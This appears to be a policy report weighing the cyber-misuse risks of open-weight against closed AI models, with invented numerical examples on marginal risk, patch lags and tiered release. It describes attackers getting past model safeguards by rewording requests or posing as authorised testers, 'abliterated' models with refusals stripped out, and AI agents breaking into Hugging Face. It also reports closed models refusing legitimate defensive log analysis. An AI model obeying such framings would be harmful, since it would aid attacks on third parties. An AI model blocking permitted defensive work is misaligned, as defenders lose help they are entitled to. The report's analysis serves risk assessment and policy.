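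The closed model Mythos Preview had already done similar work, building working exploits from 8 of them when Anthropic gave it 18 Firefox patches. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported the result in June, less than five months before Epoch AI published its own. That interval is consistent with the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI found in its hacking tests. However, Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18 is not comparable to GLM-5.3's 6 out of 6, because Anthropic counted exploits per patch, while GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fixes for each version. The exploits also had different goals, as Mythos Preview's ran code of the attacker's choosing and GLM-5.3's stole a file.

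Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some exploits, but Anthropic had switched off their safeguards for the test. Ament and colleagues met no refusals or other safeguards when they used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai itself. They had presented the task as a security exercise, which a criminal could do just as easily.

Attackers already automate related work. Google found a framework that exploited flaws that already had patches, without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Companies often leave flaws open long after a fix is available, because they test updates before installing them and many updates require downtime. Axios notes that most cyberattacks target these known flaws. An attacker may therefore have much more time than the patch gap alone allows.

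### Modified models in circulation

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download, carries thousands of abliterated versions of advanced open-weight models.

These numbers show that unrestricted models are easy to get, but they don't measure how many people use them for harm. One modified model can be listed many times, in different sizes and file formats. Novelists, security testers and researchers also have reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Hugging Face can count downloads but can't see how people use a model on their own computers.

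There is some evidence that criminals are interested in GLM-5.2. A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak within about a week of its release (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). Some only had to tell the model that they wanted to protect their company from attack. An analyst at the security firm Halcyon said that criminals who had been buying malicious chatbots or stolen access keys from each other could now build their own tools from GLM-5.2.

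The GuidePoint consultant also cautioned that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks were not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. The consultant said this in June, before the release of GLM-5.3, which needs much less help from its user.

### Which models attackers have used

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described many attempts to misuse Google's closed Gemini models. While looking for flaws in routers, one hacking group told Gemini to act as a security expert. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sent descriptions of the screen to Gemini and used the replies to decide where to tap.

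The same report described a criminal group's exploit for a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google was highly confident that the group had used AI, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe the model was Gemini but couldn't say which model the group had used. Code style is a poor way to tell one model from another.

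Google Threat Intelligence Group also found attackers using automated sign-ups and specialised software to get anonymous access to paid models. Since they went to this trouble instead of using free downloads, some attackers evidently thought the paid models were better or more convenient, as one would expect if open-weight models lag in capability. The newest open-weight models may have changed that preference since May.

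Other investigators have found attackers using open-weight models. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models to coordinate attacks on Asian organisations. According to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software (Bloomberg, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026). TeamT5 said DeepSeek's models were popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and are easy to customise.

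The doubling is weak evidence about the effect of open release. The groups may have had other reasons to attack more often, and TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so an attacker who uses one may not have downloaded the weights.

The most detailed case involves closed models. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren describes a young man in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. The security research group OALABS Research obtained the files from a server he was using. His instructions were often vague, and Claude did much of the technical work. He claimed to be carrying out an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations in total, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

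Refusal tests that use openly malicious requests miss this tactic. Safeguards have since become stricter, at least on some models, so the same approach might work less well now. Uren argues that the hacker could have automated the same work with Qwen 3.6 running on his own computer. That is plausible for simple attacks, but nobody has tested it by repeating the hacker's attacks with Qwen.

Government warnings are less specific about the models. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the alliance's leaders thought a dramatic acceleration was months away. The agencies warned about AI in general and didn't rank open-weight models against closed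 ones.

### Why counts of incidents can't rank the two

Developers of closed models can search their records for misuse and publish what they find, but self-hosted models leave no such record. Investigators can sometimes identify the model from the attacker's files or from malicious code that contacts an AI service, but they first have to find the attack and obtain that evidence. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect.

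Suppose that attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and self-hosted open-weight models in 300. The closed models' developers detect and publish 40 of their 100. Investigators identify the model in 5% of all the remaining attacks. These figures are invented, but they show how large the distortion could be:

- Closed models: 40 + 5% of 60 = 43 known attacks
- Open-weight models: 5% of 300 = 15 known attacks

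The public record would contain almost three times as many attacks with closed models as with open-weight models, even though the true number with closed models was only a third as large. If the developers of the closed models doubled their detection rate to 80%, the number of recorded attacks with those models would rise to 81, even if the actual number stayed the same. A company that looks harder for misuse can therefore appear to have a more dangerous product.

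Public reports also understate misuse of closed models if developers miss most of it, as the Ethiopian hacker's sessions suggest can happen. The lack of reports about self-hosted models is not evidence that they are safe or that they are widely used for undetected crime.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor requests much as a closed model's developer does. Ament and colleagues sent their requests through such companies and encountered no safeguards, so a host that could detect misuse may still do little to stop it.

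Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken into the company's systems in July 2026. The company did not yet know whether the agents ran on a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). OpenAI could identify the models because it was running them. If the agents had used downloaded weights on a criminal's own servers, no developer would have had the records to identify the model.

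### Open-weight models in defence

Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

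Other defenders have had similar problems. A security specialist told SC Media that he still used the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attacks.

Hugging Face's existing monitoring, which also used AI, detected the intrusion before the company turned to GLM-5.2 to work out what the attackers had done. GLM-5.2's part in the defence was therefore narrower than some accounts imply. The company advises others to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed model's developer could also address the problem by vetting defenders before an emergency and giving them a less restricted version.

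Anthropic took that approach with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access, uncovered more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had comparable models. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme, and finding a flaw does not by itself protect users. As the Firefox experiment shows, even publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it.

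Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue makes a broader case for open models. According to The Next Web, he argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Both have a point, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has AI engineers and enough computing power to run a large model, so it could switch to GLM-5.2 during an attack. A typical hospital has neither, and might not be able to install a fix quickly even if someone else's AI had found the flaw. Delangue's argument works better when a few skilled defenders can protect many people at once, as browser makers do with automatic updates.

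Even then, defenders have to be quick. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix became public at the start of a weekly cycle and GLM-5.3 needed two days to build an exploit, an attacker would have five days to use it before the update shipped. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. They make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

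## From a comparison to a judgement about open release

Comparisons can show that a model is good at hacking or easy to misuse, but they can't settle whether its developer should publish the weights. That decision depends on six questions:

1. *Capability:* Can the model carry out a dangerous task, or an important part of one?
2. *Access without safeguards:* Can a user get that help without refusals, filters, monitoring or the risk of a ban?
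3. *Able attackers:* Who wants to do the harm, can run the model and lacks only what it provides?
4. *Harm beyond existing options:* How much more could those people do with this model than with what they already have?
5. *Defences:* How much of the extra harm could others prevent or repair?
6. *Benefits:* What would people gain from the weights that a hosted service or a weaker model couldn't give them?

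Indices and head-to-head tests assess capability, and tests of safeguards assess access. Both are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, made this point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

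Comparisons reveal less about attackers. They can show what a run costs and how much help the model needs from its operator, but not how many people want to use the model to cause harm. The same paper proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before they start testing, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A score can mean different things for different attackers. For example, a model that makes occasional mistakes in a laboratory procedure may help a trained biologist, who can spot them, but mislead a novice.

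Most comparisons leave out defences, and tests of misuse don't measure benefits at all. A rough formula shows how much this matters:

extra harm = attackers × increase in chance of success × damage per success × share that defences miss

Suppose tests establish that a new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Each success does £1 million of damage, and defences stop half of the attacks. With 1,000 attackers, the extra harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × £1 million × 0.5 = £10 million. If there could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 attackers, the extra harm could be from £1 million to £100 million, and a better test of the model wouldn't narrow that range.

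### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Some attacks would succeed without the new model, so the formula counts only the increase in success. This is the idea of marginal risk, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* takes from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Wider access, customisation and local use help legitimate users as well as attackers, so a release decision also depends on benefits that a marginal-risk estimate leaves out.

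The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

The increase in risk from a release depends on the baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt, and a new open-weight model would give each a 10% chance of success. The table shows what its release adds under three assumptions about what attackers could use otherwise. All the figures are invented.

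| What attackers could use otherwise | Successes if the developer withholds the weights | Successes if it publishes them | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model with safeguards that work | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| A stronger closed model with safeguards they can bypass | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| The best existing open-weight model | 80 | 100 | 20 |

A developer deciding whether to host a model or publish its weights should use the closed model with working safeguards as the baseline, provided that nothing comparable is already available to download. If attackers can reliably get what they want from the closed model, as the Ethiopian hacker did by rewording his requests, the baseline should be the closed model with its safeguards bypassed. Once a comparable open-weight model is public, withholding the new one prevents only the harm it would enable beyond what the public model already does.

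Different attackers have different alternatives, so a single baseline is usually too simple. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 can bypass the closed model's safeguards and the other 800 have to use the existing open-weight model:

- Without the release: 200 × 12% + 800 × 8% = 24 + 64 = 88 successes
- With the release: 200 × 12% + 800 × 10% = 24 + 80 = 104 successes

The release adds 16 successes, all by people who couldn't bypass the safeguards. This may understate the added harm. Some of the 200 might switch to the weaker open-weight model because nobody can watch them use it, and then do more damage before anyone notices.

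### Small steps that add up

When releases are judged by their marginal risk, each one becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any developer appearing to have done anything dangerous.

Suppose attackers succeed in 5 out of 100 attempts with the best existing open-weight model, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 3 successes. Ten successive releases could each add 3, raising the total to 35. A fixed ceiling of 15 would have allowed the first three releases, which raise the total to 14, and stopped the fourth.

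Özcan and colleagues make a related criticism of OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, which relied partly on comparisons with existing models. They call this approach sensible at first sight but "based on a moving target", and object that OpenAI used its own framework without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Developers who never estimated the marginal risk of their own releases can therefore raise the baseline.

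A supporter of the marginal-risk approach could reply that withholding the tenth model wouldn't remove the first nine from anyone's computer. If attackers already succeed in 32 attempts out of 100, stopping the tenth release prevents 3 successes, not 30. Defenders may also handle gradual increases more easily than a single jump of the same size, because they can adapt after each one.

This reply is right about a single decision, but it leaves no one responsible for the total harm. Developers can make the problem worse by anticipating each other. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in three months, publishing now adds only three months of harm. Two developers who both reason this way may each publish a model that neither would have published without expecting the other to.

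One remedy is to judge individual releases by marginal risk and set a fixed ceiling for the series. NTIA's advice to monitor and be ready to act is consistent with this approach, but somebody has to decide in advance what result would trigger action. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that government bodies recognise restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for doing it. NTIA's verdict also concerned the models of 2024, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox two years later are a good reason to revisit that verdict, at least for hacking.

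### How much time a lag gives defenders

According to UK AISI, defenders with access to the best closed models can use the capability lag to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In July the institute described this window as short, and cited advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences.

Whether a window of four to seven months is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose they need three months to find a group of flaws with a closed model and write the fixes. After that, half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive the fixes every three months. These figures are also invented:

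- If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after five months, the fixes have been out for two months and 63% of the computers are still vulnerable.
- If it arrives after seven months, 40% are still vulnerable.
- If it arrives after five months but half of the remaining computers receive the fixes every month, 25% are still vulnerable.

In this example, faster patching helps more than two extra months of lag, but testing and downtime slow patching at many companies. Some old equipment never gets updates, so no lag is long enough for it to be patched.

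Some protections don't depend on fixing every flaw. Bengio and colleagues list multi-factor authentication, dividing networks into segments, and keeping backups offline. They also report little evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related threats, and say that AI developers have limited incentives to pay for them because they bear only part of the potential harm. UK AISI's seed grants for protecting societal systems are worth up to £4 million in total, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because organisations also protect themselves through ordinary security budgets, but they suggest that little of the money in AI goes to preparing for its misuse.

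A lag in hacking ability is a poor guide to preparation time in biology, where defenders can't send out a software update. The defences against biological threats that Bengio and colleagues list include screening orders for synthetic DNA, networks for detecting outbreaks early, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. These probably take years to build.

The length of the window is also uncertain until it closes. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that open-weight developers repeated the April jump in hacking ability about as quickly as the earlier lags implied, but this is only one case. The next jump might depend on a technique that rivals find harder to copy, or a developer might decide not to publish a model that achieves it. Planning for the short end of the range would be prudent, because wasting some money by preparing too early is better than leaving systems exposed to a model that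 nobody can withdraw.

### What irreversibility adds

A developer can't take back a model after publishing it, so waiting to publish is more valuable when the developer expects to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would do 1,000 units of net harm if published. Three more months of testing would cost users 30 units of benefit:

- If the tests were certain to reveal the danger, waiting would prevent 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units of expected harm, which is well worth the cost.
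- If they had only a one-in-five chance of revealing it, waiting would prevent 20 units, which is less than the cost.

Hosting the model while testing continues is often a good compromise, because users get many of the benefits immediately and the developer can still restrict the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The irreversibility of releasing weights is a much weaker reason to wait when an equally capable open-weight model is already public, because the harm is then hard to prevent anyway. It also can't justify waiting indefinitely, since there is always another test to run.

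The tests cover the weights as published, but other people can change them afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how users fine-tune a model, merge it with others, connect it to tools and upload the result for someone else to modify. Nobody has to evaluate these versions before people use them. The risk from a published model can grow as people improve it, or shrink as defences improve and the model becomes outdated. A developer has to estimate both before release and cannot correct the decision later.

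### Arguments for publishing and for restriction

Open weights allow research that a hosted service doesn't. UK AISI uses them for some of its own safety work, including its Model Transparency team's work. Anyone can audit a downloaded model, adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, or use it privately without depending on a provider.

That independence also provides resilience. If a few companies control every capable model, an outage or a policy change at one of them affects all its customers at once, including those defending against an attack. Hugging Face was able to investigate its break-in because it could run GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help.

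Supporters also make an economic case. The Business Software Alliance, an American trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that many industries benefit from their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes that the United States respond with a "safe harbor" for them. If American developers stopped publishing open weights, many users would presumably choose Chinese models instead of closed ones.

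Nobody has measured the economic benefit well. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software could eventually contribute about 2.2% of global GDP. They acknowledge there are few studies of open-weight models themselves. Even a good estimate for all open-weight models wouldn't show what the most capable one adds, because a student or a small business may do just as well with a model six months older.

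The case for restricting the most capable models relies on the possibility of rare but very large harms. Defenders have to protect every way in, because attackers need only one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an early poll in which experts increasingly thought that AI might favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found attackers already had the advantage in biosecurity and that AI might increase it. If these judgements are right, giving attackers and defenders the same model helps attackers more.

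Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly. They do not oppose openness, and they worry that one serious incident could turn the public against it.

Neither the case for restriction nor the case for openness is strong enough to cover every model. Restriction is hard to justify for a model that adds little to what people can already download, and the benefits of openness are a weak reason to publish a model that could help someone cause a pandemic. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations.

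### Tiered release

*Tiered release* would set conditions according to a model's level of risk. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish an advanced model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. In a later article, Özcan and colleagues suggest that some weights might go only to verified users with approved purposes, much as some medical databases do now.

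*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* has a more detailed scheme with three tiers:

| Tier | Intended use | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training, with deliberately limited capability | Anyone can download them |
| Exploration | Research and development, below the frontier | Open for weaker models; registration, identity checks or hosted access for stronger ones |
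| Frontier | The most capable systems and the most serious uses | No public download; vetted organisations get monitored access |

Regulators would assess each model's capability, autonomy, field of application, intended use and demonstrated safety, and apply the highest tier that any of these indicated. A model specialised in biological design could therefore face stricter conditions than a general model of equal ability, and calling a powerful agent educational wouldn't put it in the learning tier. Developers of open-weight models would also have to show that their safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, which few current safeguards do.

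A tier for models "at or near the frontier" could bring back the problem of the rising baseline. This year's frontier model may fall into a lower tier next year because better models exist, even though it is just as dangerous. MAIAM partly avoids this by giving tests of dangerous capabilities the most weight at the boundary. Those tests need fixed thresholds, which can't be derived from a capability lag.

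Restricted downloads are also vulnerable to leaks. If a developer gives the weights to 500 verified organisations and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. Hosted access avoids this, but it also gives up much of the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive. And a scheme in one country wouldn't stop a developer in another from publishing an equivalent model.

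### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai used a small version of tiered release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios reported that the company held back the weights, citing the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's ability to build exploits improved more than the company had intended. Unplanned gains like this are a good reason to test a model before publishing it.

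Z.ai also presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were released.

Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with open-weight developers, responded on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to take full control of any target on ExploitBench. That was fair evidence about Kimi K3 but weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on the same benchmark and later built working attacks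 on Firefox.

Two weeks is enough time for a few partners to fix urgent flaws, but not for most organisations to install the fixes. In the patching example above, delaying the open-weight model by two weeks would reduce the share of computers that are vulnerable from 63% to 57%. The delay could do more good if Z.ai learned something that changed the release, but Anthropic later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques.

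The delay is over, and the weights are public. The licence allows people to run, modify and fine-tune the model, but noze's *GLM-5.3* describes one added condition. A company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $10 billion, counting its affiliates' revenue, must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosting companies but none over a criminal with a private copy. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

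### The American testing framework

The main US policy on testing before release comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order established a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to powerful models so that it can evaluate their cybersecurity risks. Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August without publishing it.

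People briefed on the White House's AI framework told Axios that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework also stated that nothing in it restricted open models after their release. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

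Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the same meeting they might add open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include these models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

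It is unclear whether the White House has made that change. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews, so the companies that a change would affect most may know the least about it.

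Both the exemption and the reported change base the decision to review a model on how its capability compares with the frontier. This comparison is a poor measure of misuse risk because it ignores safeguards, and it is also hard to apply. Axios's sources said that the framework had no clear definition of "state of the art". In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed model on a general index, but on simulated network attacks it matched a leading closed model from June. Officials could reasonably classify it as state of the art or not.

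Testing before release is arguably more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because an open release cannot be reversed. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice acknowledges how hard open-weight models are to monitor after release and encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

The best argument for the American exemption is that most leading open-weight models are Chinese. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that a framework built on voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Reviewing only American open-weight models would burden their developers without affecting the models that concern officials most. This argument supports finding other measures for Chinese models, but it doesn't show that an American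 open-weight model needs less testing than a closed one.

By mid-October the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, including support for American competitors and bans on government purchases. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can also help, but only at certain chokepoints.
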